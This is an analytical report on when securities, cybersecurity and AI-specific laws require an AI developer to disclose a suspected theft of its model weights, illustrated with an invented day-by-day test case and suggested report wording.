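Suppose a developer's weights are worth $10 billion to it, and its investigators estimate a 20% chance that someone copied them. Both figures are invented. If copying destroyed all of that value, the expected loss would be $2 billion (20% of $10 billion). How much that matters depends on the company, so the table uses two invented companies and Anthropic, which is worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

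| Company | Total value | Expected loss of $2 billion | Certain loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI developer (invented) | $50 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Anthropic at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Technology group with an AI lab (invented) | $4 trillion | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The law sets no percentage above which a loss is material. Accountants often start from 5%, a rule of thumb that SEC staff warned companies in 1999 not to rely on exclusively. If a company worth $1.5 trillion faced a 20% chance that its weights had been stolen, the expected loss would reach 5% of the company's value only if the weights were worth at least $375 billion. On this calculation alone, a very large developer might never have to disclose a suspected theft.

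The calculation overstates the loss in one way, because the developer still has its weights and can keep selling access to the model. A newer model will probably replace it within a year, and a spy agency that keeps its copy secret will not compete for customers.

Customers may stop trusting a developer that cannot protect its model weights, and governments may restrict its business. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus Anthropic published for investors before selling shares describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The prospectus also warns that a failure to keep foreign state actors away from the company's technology, or even a perceived failure, could lead to regulatory action, reputational damage and lost business.

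After telling investors this, a company would find it awkward to argue that a probable theft doesn't matter to them. It could reply that the prospectus lists many risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of them, and not every event that relates to one will be material.

The share price may not settle the question. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares rose as high as $114.99 but had fallen about 17%, to around $95, by early afternoon. Nobody could detect a change of 0.13% amid movements that large. When a company's shares are volatile, the lack of a large fall after an announcement is poor evidence that investors didn't care, though a large fall would be good evidence that they did.

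### Which developers have to file

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been public companies for years. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, went public that June. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, so it now has to comply with Item 1.05.

Filing a prospectus does not by itself create a duty to file 8-Ks. If an intruder had reached Anthropic's weight store in early November, the four-day 8-K deadline would not have applied. But people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a prospectus that omits a material fact, so the company would have had to decide before the sale whether to disclose the intrusion in the prospectus. The company may face more pressure to disclose at that point than at any later time.

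OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company filed a confidential draft in June 2026 and gives its valuation as $852 billion. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. Until OpenAI goes public, it has no duty under Item 1.05. Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, though, so OpenAI would risk a fraud claim if it told investors in a funding round that nobody had ever accessed its weights when it knew someone had. The securities rules would not have required it to announce the 2023 intrusion into its messaging systems.

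Foreign companies listed in New York, such as Alibaba, have a lighter duty. They must file a Form 6-K only for material incidents that they disclose or publicize abroad, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders. If such a company tells nobody about a suspected theft, it does not have to file. Mistral AI and DeepSeek are private, so these rules do not apply to them.

### Labs inside larger companies

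Materiality is assessed for the company whose shares people buy, which for Google DeepMind is its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a theft that would threaten the survival of an independent lab might cost Alphabet less than the amount its market value changes in an ordinary week.

A stolen frontier model is equally dangerous to the public no matter who trained it, but the securities rules are most likely to expose a theft from a smaller developer and least likely to expose one from the richest companies. The rules are meant to protect investors, and any benefit to the rest of the public is incidental.

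If investors bought shares in a technology group because of its lead in AI, the weights matter more than the lab's current revenue suggests. The thief's identity may also be important, because a company breached by a foreign intelligence service can face investigations and lose government contracts even if the stolen files have little commercial value.

### Microsoft and filings without a finding

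Microsoft, for example, filed under Item 1.05 about an intrusion that had caused it no measurable financial harm. On January 12, 2024, it detected that hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had been in its corporate email, and it filed four business days later, on January 19. It reported that the hackers had copied information from a very small percentage of employee accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The incident had not materially affected Microsoft's operations, and the company had not determined whether it was reasonably likely to affect its finances.

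On March 8, Microsoft amended the filing. It had found that the hackers were using information from the emails to gain, or try to gain, access to some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It still had not determined the financial impact.

A suspected weight theft could develop in the same way, with confirmed access leading to a more serious suspicion that is never resolved. Microsoft's disclosure shows that a very large company can tell investors about such an incident before resolving it. However, Microsoft knew from the start that the hackers had taken emails. It also filed under Item 1.05, which applies only to material incidents, without ever calling the incident material. Several other companies' filings were ambiguous in the same way.

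In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, advised companies to stop using Item 1.05 of Form 8-K to disclose cyber incidents that they had judged immaterial or had not yet assessed for materiality (Loeb & Loeb, *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*). He worried that investors would assume every Item 1.05 filing reported a material incident. Companies should instead disclose these incidents under another item, such as Item 8.01 for "other events". If a company later found the incident material, it would have four business days from then to file under Item 1.05.

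Gerding also said that if a company concludes that a plainly serious incident is material while its effects are still unclear, the company should file under Item 1.05 at once, state that it has not determined the impact, and amend the filing later. A small developer that no longer knows who holds its main model could be in this position.

Companies followed the advice, and Greenberg Traurig finds that they increasingly use Item 8.01 to report incidents they don't consider material. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 cyber incident filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of filing data, gives the example of Upbound Group, which in 2026 reported incidents under Item 8.01 as not material and promised to reassess if the facts changed.

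Item 8.01 lets a developer disclose a suspected theft early without conceding that the incident is material. Disclosure under this item is voluntary and has no deadline. The developer must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, and it would have trouble justifying an assessment that it still called "ongoing" after six months.

### F5 and the delay for national security

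A company may delay an Item 1.05 filing if the US Attorney General determines that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days past the normal deadline, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, for a total of up to 120. Any longer delay would need the SEC's approval.

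The company cannot grant itself this delay, and requesting one does not extend the filing deadline. If the Attorney General refuses or hasn't answered by the deadline, the company must file.

F5, which makes networking and security products, used the provision in 2025. It learned on August 9 that a hacking group working for a foreign state had got into its systems. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, and F5 disclosed the intrusion on October 15, 67 days after discovering it. The hackers had kept access for a long time and downloaded files, including source code for its BIG-IP products and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. F5 released software updates on the day of the disclosure, and its shares fell more than 10% the next day.

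If F5 was still within its four-business-day deadline when the Justice Department acted on September 12, it must have decided that the incident was material no earlier than September 8, about a month after learning of it. Even in October, F5 had not found a material impact on its operations. The case suggests that a month of investigation before the materiality decision may be acceptable, although no court has ruled on it.

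The theft of F5's source code resembles a theft of model weights, except that F5 could use the delay to prepare updates for its customers. An AI developer can replace its credentials and close the gap in its network, but no update will disable a copy of its weights on someone else's computer. The better argument for delaying disclosure of a weight theft is that disclosure might reveal how the government learned of it. The Justice Department's December 2023 guidelines cover disclosures that could expose a confidential source or national security information.

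### Hypothetical risks that have already happened

On October 22, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they described intrusions connected to SolarWinds, a software firm whose updates Russian hackers had tampered with in 2020. The disclosures came before Item 1.05 took effect, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

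| Company | Penalty | The SEC's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described intrusions and their risks in generic terms although it knew of its own |
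| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of source code the hackers took or how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

The Unisys case most resembles a suspected weight theft. The SEC found that gaps in the company's investigation kept it from identifying the full scope of the intrusion. A developer that has lost nine days of traffic logs has a similar gap. If its next quarterly report warns only that hackers "could" gain access to its weights, it presents access that it knows has happened as a mere possibility. The fuller statement described under SB 53 would avoid this problem.

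The Mimecast case is a warning to a developer that confirms a theft but describes it vaguely. A disclosure that "certain proprietary files" were stolen, for example, could refer to old test data or to the weights of the developer's best model.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements, arguing that the SEC was judging the companies in hindsight over immaterial details. Their view has since gained influence. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026), the SEC dropped the remainder of its separate case against SolarWinds on November 20, 2025. A federal judge had dismissed most of that case in July 2024. A developer that used evasive wording in its disclosure might therefore face less risk from the SEC than it would have in 2024.

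Shareholders can still sue. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw that might have exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts on its Google+ social network. It kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not confirm whose data the flaw had affected. It found no evidence of misuse and did not announce the problem until a newspaper exposed it in October. Between March and October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed.

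In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the shareholders' lawsuit over those reports to proceed, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle it. A settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires, and the case involved an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators. But the ruling makes it risky to rely on missing logs or a parent company's size to justify reporting no change.

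### Attempts to repeal the rule

Item 1.05 is still in force as of December 2026. River Financial filed under it in June 2026 and amended the filing three times, as *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes.

The rule's future is uncertain. Peirce and Uyeda opposed it when the SEC adopted it, and LexBlog links doubts about its survival to the commission's Republican majority and Paul Atkins's appointment as chair in April 2025. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal it. The SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page shows that the request also covers foreign companies' reporting duty on Form 6-K.

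On April 10, 2026, five trade associations again asked the SEC to rescind or considerably narrow both Item 1.05 and the duty to describe cyber risks in annual reports, according to Gharia (2026) in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), treats the existing duties as binding. The SEC proposed cutting disclosure requirements in November 2026, but the changes described in Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* concerned executive pay.

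Opponents' main objection, raised before the SEC adopted the rule, was that announcing an attack while it was under way could tip off the intruder and attract others who had not known about the weakness. In a suspected weight theft, an early filing might lead the thief to hide the copy more carefully before investigators could trace it. The SEC addressed part of the objection by dropping technical detail from the filing and allowing the Attorney General to delay it. If the rule were repealed, public developers would still have their older duties not to mislead investors, but they would have no deadline for announcing an intrusion.

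### The test case under Item 1.05

Suppose the developer in the test case is worth $50 billion and its weights are worth $10 billion. Suppose also that its investigators put the chance that the weights were copied at 20% on Day 3 and 60% after the government agency's message on Day 20. These figures are also invented. The latest filing dates allow for a weekend but not for public holidays.

| Day | Expected loss | Position under Item 1.05 |
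|---|---|---|
| 0: suspicious login | Too early to estimate | No confirmed incident; no filing |
| 3: access confirmed, logs missing | $2 billion, or 4% of the company | Must assess materiality; if it decides that day that the incident is material, it files by Day 9 at the latest |
| 20: agency suspects copying | $6 billion, or 12% of the company | Very hard to call immaterial; if it decides that day, it files by Day 26 at the latest |
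| 60: inquiry closes without a finding | Still $6 billion, unless the inquiry changed the estimate | Any filing should already have happened, unless the Attorney General delayed it |

On Day 3 the developer could reasonably take a little longer to search for other records of the traffic. It could not wait until Day 60, because the SEC made no exception for open investigations. A cautious company would probably file by the middle of the second week. A less cautious one might announce the intrusion under Item 8.01 while it continued to assess whether the incident was material. As a signatory to the EU Code, the developer must also send the AI Office its first report by Day 8. That report doesn't trigger the SEC's filing deadline, but the company would then find it difficult to claim that it hadn't understood what had happened.

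If the developer belonged to the $4 trillion technology group, the expected loss would be 0.05% of the group's value on Day 3 and 0.15% on Day 20. The group could use financial grounds to defend a decision not to file, but this would be harder if the agency suspected that a foreign government was involved.

Another difficulty is that the developer may not be free to repeat the agency's message. An agency that wants silence has to persuade the Attorney General to delay the filing, because its own request does not change the deadline. Successive delays could move a filing due on Day 26 to Day 56, then Day 86 and at most Day 146. A developer that had already filed on Day 9 would have to consider whether the message called for an amendment.

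Executives who know about the intrusion should not trade the company's shares during this time. In 2018, the SEC advised companies to consider restricting such trading until they disclose an incident.

Closing the inquiry on Day 60 does not make the incident immaterial, because the developer has not ruled out copying and its likelihood still depends on the evidence. If the developer had decided earlier that the incident was immaterial and a copy of its model then turned up on Day 205, it would have to reassess the incident without unreasonable delay. If it then concluded that the incident was material, it would have four business days from that decision to file.

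## General cybersecurity laws that act on less certainty

Several cybersecurity laws that don't mention AI could require a report of the intrusion in the test case, even though nobody has been hurt and nobody can prove the weights were copied. The EU's NIS2 directive can require a report if an incident was capable of exposing trade secrets. Reporting rules in US defense contracts cover copying that "may have occurred". The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives companies 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe a covered incident has occurred.

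It is much less certain whether these laws cover AI developers. CIRCIA's reporting duty has not taken effect. NIS2 applies to listed types of company, and AI developers are not on the list. The defense rules apply to military information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which weights usually are not.

### CIRCIA's pending rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

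The final text of CISA's incident reporting rule is not public. The law firm Wiley writes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how much CISA changed in response to comments, many of which asked for a narrower rule. CISA can revise its definitions and examples, but not the statute, which requires a report within 72 hours after a company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred.

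The proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), explains reasonable belief in more detail than New York or Illinois does its similar phrase. Some commenters wanted the reporting clock to start only when a company had confirmed an incident. CISA disagreed and called reasonable belief "a much lower threshold". A company may first do preliminary analysis to rule out innocent causes, but CISA expects this to take hours, not days. It also expects technical experts to form the belief, so a company could not wait for its executives to be convinced.

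In the test case, three days pass between the alert and the confirmation of access. CISA might well ask why confirmation took so long. If the developer's security staff had good reason to believe on Day 1 that an intruder was in the weight store, the report would be due on Day 4.

### AI developers and their cloud hosts

A company must be in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors to be covered. The sectors include information technology but not AI, and CISA reads them broadly enough to include most American companies. Its examples of organizations outside them include law firms, advertising firms and think tanks. A company in a sector is covered if it exceeds the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. For software publishers that limit is $47 million in annual revenue, less than a tenth of California's $500 million threshold for a "large" frontier developer.

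The proposal also covers companies of any size that knowingly supply software or IT services to the federal government, and they would have to report even incidents unrelated to their government customers. For example, a developer that sells a chatbot to one federal agency would have to report a qualifying intrusion into the system that stores an unreleased model's weights. Large American developers would probably meet at least one of the two criteria, size or federal supply, unless CISA has narrowed them.

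A cloud company that hosts the weights would report only incidents that substantially affect its own systems or business. If an intruder logs in to rented servers with an engineer's stolen password, the cloud service has worked as designed, so the developer is responsible for reporting the incident.

If the intruder got in through a compromised cloud provider or other outside supplier, the developer must report the unauthorized access regardless of how serious it was. CISA attributes this lower threshold to the 2020 attack through SolarWinds' software updates. In the test case, nobody has yet established how the intruder got the engineer's credentials. If they leaked from a contractor that manages the developer's network, confirmed access would be enough to require a report.

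### Possible copying as a loss of confidentiality

Otherwise the developer must reasonably believe that the incident led to a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability" of its systems. The loss must be actual. CISA reads the statute as excluding incidents that only put a company at risk, such as blocked phishing emails or stolen passwords that the company disabled before anyone used them.

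A developer could use this to argue that possible copying is only a risk. But in CISA's view, an intruder who gets into a system with stolen credentials has already caused a loss of confidentiality, so the only remaining question is whether the loss is substantial. That depends on its type, volume, impact and duration. Persistent access by an outsider and meaningful exfiltration typically qualify as substantial, and even brief access to certain high-value systems could.

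CISA's examples of high-value access are privileged credentials and a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to a network. An intruder can use these to reach everything else. Weights differ in that they don't give access to other systems, but they may be the most valuable files the company has. By Day 3 an intruder has reached them, and the developer has no traffic logs for nine days. The case for reporting is strong even if the developer doesn't believe the weights were copied.

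The best counterargument is that the loss might not be substantial if the intruder reached only encrypted files. CISA advises unsure companies to report anyway or to call and ask.

If a company did not report, CISA could demand information, then issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. It could also refer the company to officials who can bar it from federal contracts. The company would not face an automatic fine, but a developer that depends on government business might fear being barred more than California's $1 million penalty.

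### NIS2 and incidents "capable of" causing harm

NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If it is still dealing with the incident by then, it sends a progress report and submits the final report later.

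An incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. The words "capable of causing" make this much easier to prove, because a company must know that an incident happened but not that it caused any of this harm.

A 2024 Commission implementing regulation sets more specific tests for cloud providers, data centers, search engines and some other digital companies. For them, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, "the exfiltration of trade secrets" or a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of an unpublished frontier model easily fit that definition.

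The trade-secret test fits the developer's position on Day 3 almost exactly, because an intruder in the weight store is capable of exfiltrating the weights. Under the regulation's preamble, a company is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. The developer is certain that the intruder had access, and that access made copying possible, so doubt about whether the weights were copied is no reason to delay reporting.

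Google, Microsoft and Amazon plainly belong to one of those groups because they sell cloud computing. A developer that only offers its model over the internet might also belong, since NIS2 defines a cloud service as remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble mentions software sold as a service. The developer could argue that its customers buy answers from a model and never administer computing resources. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but that is also debatable.

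Corporate structure creates another gap. The trade-secret test concerns the secrets of "the relevant entity". If a technology group sells cloud services in Europe through an Irish subsidiary but its American parent owns the weights, the subsidiary could claim that the incident did not endanger its own secrets. The subsidiary might still have to report under one of the other tests if it shares systems with its parent.

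NIS2 requires EU member states to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies it classes as "essential", which include large cloud providers.

### Copying that "may have occurred"

A standard US Defense Department contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause defines an incident as actions on computer networks that result in a compromise or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A compromise includes a breach of security policy in which the disclosure or loss of information, or its copying to unauthorized media, "may have occurred".

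A contractor that finds an intruder in a protected system has discovered a reportable incident, even if it can't tell whether anything was copied. The word "discovery" usually suggests certainty, as the dispute over SB 53's wording showed, but that matters much less here because what the contractor discovers can be a possibility.

The clause also partly addresses missing evidence by requiring the contractor to preserve what remains. The contractor must review its systems for signs of compromise and keep images of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report so that the department can examine them. This would not recover the nine days of lost logs.

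The clause is limited mainly to a contractor's unclassified systems that hold "covered defense information", meaning sensitive material that the contractor received from the department or produced for it. A commercial model's weights are not such material. The clause might cover weights that a developer has trained further on restricted military documents, or weights stored on the same system as such documents. Otherwise, a developer could have its best model stolen without triggering the clause.

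The developer also needs a contract that includes it. In July 2025 the department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside the normal procurement rules. The standard clauses apply to such an agreement only if the parties add them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI and the department did.

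Suppliers to the rest of the government will soon have similar duties. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that rules close to completion will require contractors holding "controlled unclassified information" to report breaches within 72 hours. A stricter January 2025 draft gave contractors eight hours and expressly covered suspected as well as confirmed incidents. Like the defense clause, these rules protect the government's information, so they would cover model weights only in unusual cases.

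### When a company is "aware" under the GDPR

The GDPR requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a company aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first carry out a short investigation, during which the 72 hours do not run.

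This standard requires more than mere suspicion but much less than proof, and the Board's guidelines illustrate it with a lost USB stick. If an employee loses a stick of unencrypted customer records, the company may never learn whether anyone read them. But losing the data is itself a breach, so the company must still notify, and it becomes aware of the breach when it realizes the stick is gone. A company whose model weights are copied still has the weights, so it hasn't lost data in this way. However, the GDPR also counts unauthorized access as a breach, so if an intruder opened a database of customer records, the company would be in much the same position as if it had lost the stick.

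The EU's Code of Practice doesn't define "aware", and the Board's reading is probably the best available guide to its meaning. That reading would support starting the Code's five-day period on Day 3 of the test case, though it doesn't bind anyone interpreting the Code.

The GDPR rarely applies to weights because it covers only personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable person. Training adjusts every weight in response to a huge number of documents, so no single weight is a record of anybody. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

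Theft makes it easier to extract private details from a model, because whoever holds the weights can remove its filters and query it without limit. A developer whose own tests had recovered such details would struggle to argue that the model is anonymous. The developer could still argue that someone who steals a frontier model is unlikely to use it to find private details such as phone numbers, and that the risk to the people concerned is too small to report.

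The other data the intruder could see is a more practical basis for a GDPR notification. The engineer's account might also have given access to staff records or users' conversations. The authority would learn of the break-in from a notification about those, even if it didn't mention the weights, which it wouldn't have to.

### What low thresholds have produced

The GDPR is also the main source of evidence on over-reporting. In September 2018, four months after it took effect, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to the office's staff, that they didn't have to report anything. Some were reporting to be transparent, others because they thought they had to report everything.

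Formal reports rose from about 3,300 in the year before the law to about 14,000 in its first year. The regulator closed more than 12,000 of them that year. More than 82% needed no action from the organization, and fewer than 60 (less than 0.5%) led to a fine or an improvement plan.

Some of the 82% of reports may still have been necessary. For example, a hospital that emails a patient's results to the wrong address may have to report it, even if the regulator then reasonably finds that the hospital has already done what it should. The one-third figure is better evidence of confusion, but it refers to calls, and the conversation presumably stopped many callers from filing a report.

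Part of the surge was temporary. British reports fell to about 11,900 in 2019–20 and 9,500 in 2020–21, perhaps because organizations had learned where the threshold was, although the pandemic makes the second figure hard to interpret. Across Europe, however, notifications rose from an average of 363 a day in the year to January 2025 to 443 a day in the following year, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, and extending the deadline from 72 hours to 96.

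CISA expects its proposed CIRCIA rule to produce more than 200,000 reports by 2033, at a cost of over $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is about $13,000 per report, including the government's costs and those of companies that never have anything to report. But the rule might cover 316,000 organizations, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, so each would file less than one report on average over the whole period.

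These numbers are a poor guide for frontier AI because so few companies are involved. The EU Code's safety chapter is estimated to cover at most 15 developers. If each filed one needless report a month, the authorities would get 180 a year, about 1% of the number the British regulator received in the GDPR's first year. An AI office with only a few staff could still struggle, because judging whether a foreign intelligence service has copied a model takes more expertise than judging a misdirected email.

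In Britain, many companies report defensively when a threshold is vague and failing to report can be expensive, and a developer's lawyers would probably do the same. The number of unnecessary reports depends on which event triggers the duty. Large companies see suspicious logins all the time, so a duty to report each one would make the serious cases hard to find. Confirmed access to a weight store should be rare, and if it turns out to be common, the authorities would have good reason to want to know.

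Britain's original rules for essential services, based on the directive that NIS2 replaced, required reports only of incidents that had disrupted a service. The government concluded that this high threshold caused regulators to miss serious attacks, including ones in which hackers had got into a system without interrupting the service. Its bill of November 2025 extended the reporting duty to incidents capable of having a significant impact.

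### The test case under the four laws

The table is based on assumptions that favor coverage: CISA's final rule is in force and matches the proposal, the developer counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 and owns its weights, and the weight store also holds covered defense information under a contract with the standard clause. A further assumption is that the store contains no personal data.

| Day | CIRCIA | NIS2 | Defense clause | GDPR |
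|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: suspicious login | No report yet; analysis should start at once | No report yet | Arguably a report by Day 3 | No report |
| 3: access confirmed, logs missing | Report due by Day 6 | Early warning by Day 4, notification by Day 6 | Report due by Day 6 | No report |
| 20: agency suspects copying | Update due promptly | Covered in the next report | No new deadline | No report |
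| 60: inquiry closes without a finding | Developer may tell CISA that the incident is over | Final report due about Day 90 | Evidence kept until at least Day 96 | No report |

The defense clause might apply on Day 0 because using credentials on an unknown machine could already be a breach of security policy in which disclosure "may have occurred". Most contractors would first want to rule out that the machine was just a new laptop. Under NIS2, the developer would send a progress report around Day 36 because its inquiry would still be open.

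CIRCIA covers investigations that end without a definite answer. A company must keep CISA updated until it states that the incident has "concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved". CISA accepts this statement if the company has fixed the cause and believes in good faith that further investigation would find nothing substantial. If a copy of the model appeared on Day 205, the statement would no longer hold, and the developer would have to report again.

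Under less generous assumptions, most of the laws in the table would not require a report. In December 2026, CIRCIA requires nothing of a private developer. A developer that sells only access to its model, and stores its weights apart from military and personal data, can dispute whether NIS2 applies to it and would owe no report under the other two laws.

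## What reports contain and what outsiders can infer

When one of these laws requires a report, the report's value depends on whether readers can distinguish what the developer has established from what it only suspects. California and New York require reports to contain four short items, none of which covers how sure the developer is. The public won't see the reports, only anonymized annual summaries. Because the state laws so rarely require a developer to report a theft, the absence of a report is almost no evidence that the developer's weights are safe.

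### Four items in California and New York

AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) list the same contents for a report of a critical safety incident:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was connected with internal use of a frontier model

These items are easier to complete for an event with an obvious date and cause than for a suspected theft. In the test case, the alert came on Day 0, but the intruder may have had access for some time before that, and any copying most likely took place during the nine days without logs, so no single date is correct. The company also can't answer yes or no to the item on internal use until investigators know whether a person or one of its own coding agents used the engineer's credentials.

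A developer has the most room to describe its doubts in the item on reasons. A company reporting in New York on a "reasonable belief" could list there the facts that support the belief and the facts it still lacks. But neither statute requires this, and a developer could comply with a single sentence, whether confident or vague.

The two state offices could fix this without new legislation. Both statutes require a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which leaves room for a fifth that marks how certain each claim is. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar practice in Goals, Methods, and Failures, a scheme for classifying AI incidents that marks every label "known" or "potential" to show how firmly it applies. A report of suspected theft would need a separate marker for each part of the event, since access is known and copying is only potential. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a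 Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists California's triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risks for years. With these markers, officials could triage a large number of reports much faster.

In both states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. This matters most in New York, where a developer must report within 72 hours and will often know very little by then. If it learned something important three weeks later, it would not have to update its report.

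### The Commission's template and a securities filing

The European Commission's template for general-purpose models is longer. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, with fields that follow the Code of Practice. According to act legal, it has nine items, and an initial report covers the first seven:

- the start and end dates, or the best approximations
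- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the provider's response
- what the provider recommends that the authorities do

The last of these could be useful after a suspected theft, because a developer can't search other people's servers but could ask the AI Office to find out whether any national security service has seen a copy of its model. The remaining two items, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, can come later.

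If a provider lacks some of the information, it records that fact. But act legal noticed that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three. This gap is more serious for a suspected theft than for most incidents, because "we do not know whether anyone copied the weights" is worse news in a final report, when the investigators have given up, than on Day 8, when they are still looking.

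The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have such a field. It also has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the company became aware that it was reportable. An official could use these to see how long the company took after detecting the incident to recognize that it was reportable.

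Companies write securities filings under Item 1.05 for investors, so the filings describe what an incident means for the business and can leave out technical detail. Of these documents, only the Item 1.05 filing is immediately public and names the company.

| | California and New York | Commission's template | Item 1.05 filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Date of the incident | Start and end, approximate if necessary | Material aspects of timing |
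| Events | Short statement | Chain of events and evidence | Material aspects of nature and scope |
| Effects | No separate item | Harm and victims | Actual or reasonably likely impact on the company |
| Missing facts | No item | Provider records what is missing | Company states what it has not determined |
| Later information | Optional amendment | Update every four weeks until resolved | Amendment once the missing facts are known |
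| First reader | State office | AI Office | Everyone |

### Wording a report for the test case

Suppose the developer in the test case sends its first report to the AI Office on Day 8. An accurate description could be as short as this:

> On Day 3 we confirmed that an intruder using an engineer's credentials had entered the system that stores our model's weights. Nine days of outbound-traffic logs are missing, so we cannot tell whether the intruder copied the weights. We have found no copy elsewhere and know of no resulting harm, but we would not expect to detect a copy that the intruder kept private.

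"Confirmed" applies only to the access. A vaguer sentence, such as "we confirmed a security incident involving our model weights", would let one reader assume a theft and another assume a failed login.

The sentence about the logs states the uncertainty and the reason for it, which avoids the problem with "no evidence" statements described under SB 53. "The intruder may have copied the weights" would be too vague, because "may" covers anything from a remote possibility to near certainty.

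Readers can see from the draft's final clause that the failed search for copies is weak evidence against theft, since a spy agency would keep its copy private.

The draft leaves out any estimate of probability. An estimate would help the reader, but a single figure such as "20%" would hide how far experts can differ over the same evidence, so a range with a reason for each end would be better. The company's lawyers would probably cut the estimate, since shareholders could quote it in a lawsuit.

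After Day 20, the developer could add two sentences if the government agency allowed it: "A government agency has told us that it suspects copying. We have not seen its evidence." The second sentence helps keep readers from mistaking the agency's suspicion for the developer's own finding. If the AI Office had heard about the suspected theft from the same agency, that sentence would also help keep it from treating the developer's report as independent confirmation.

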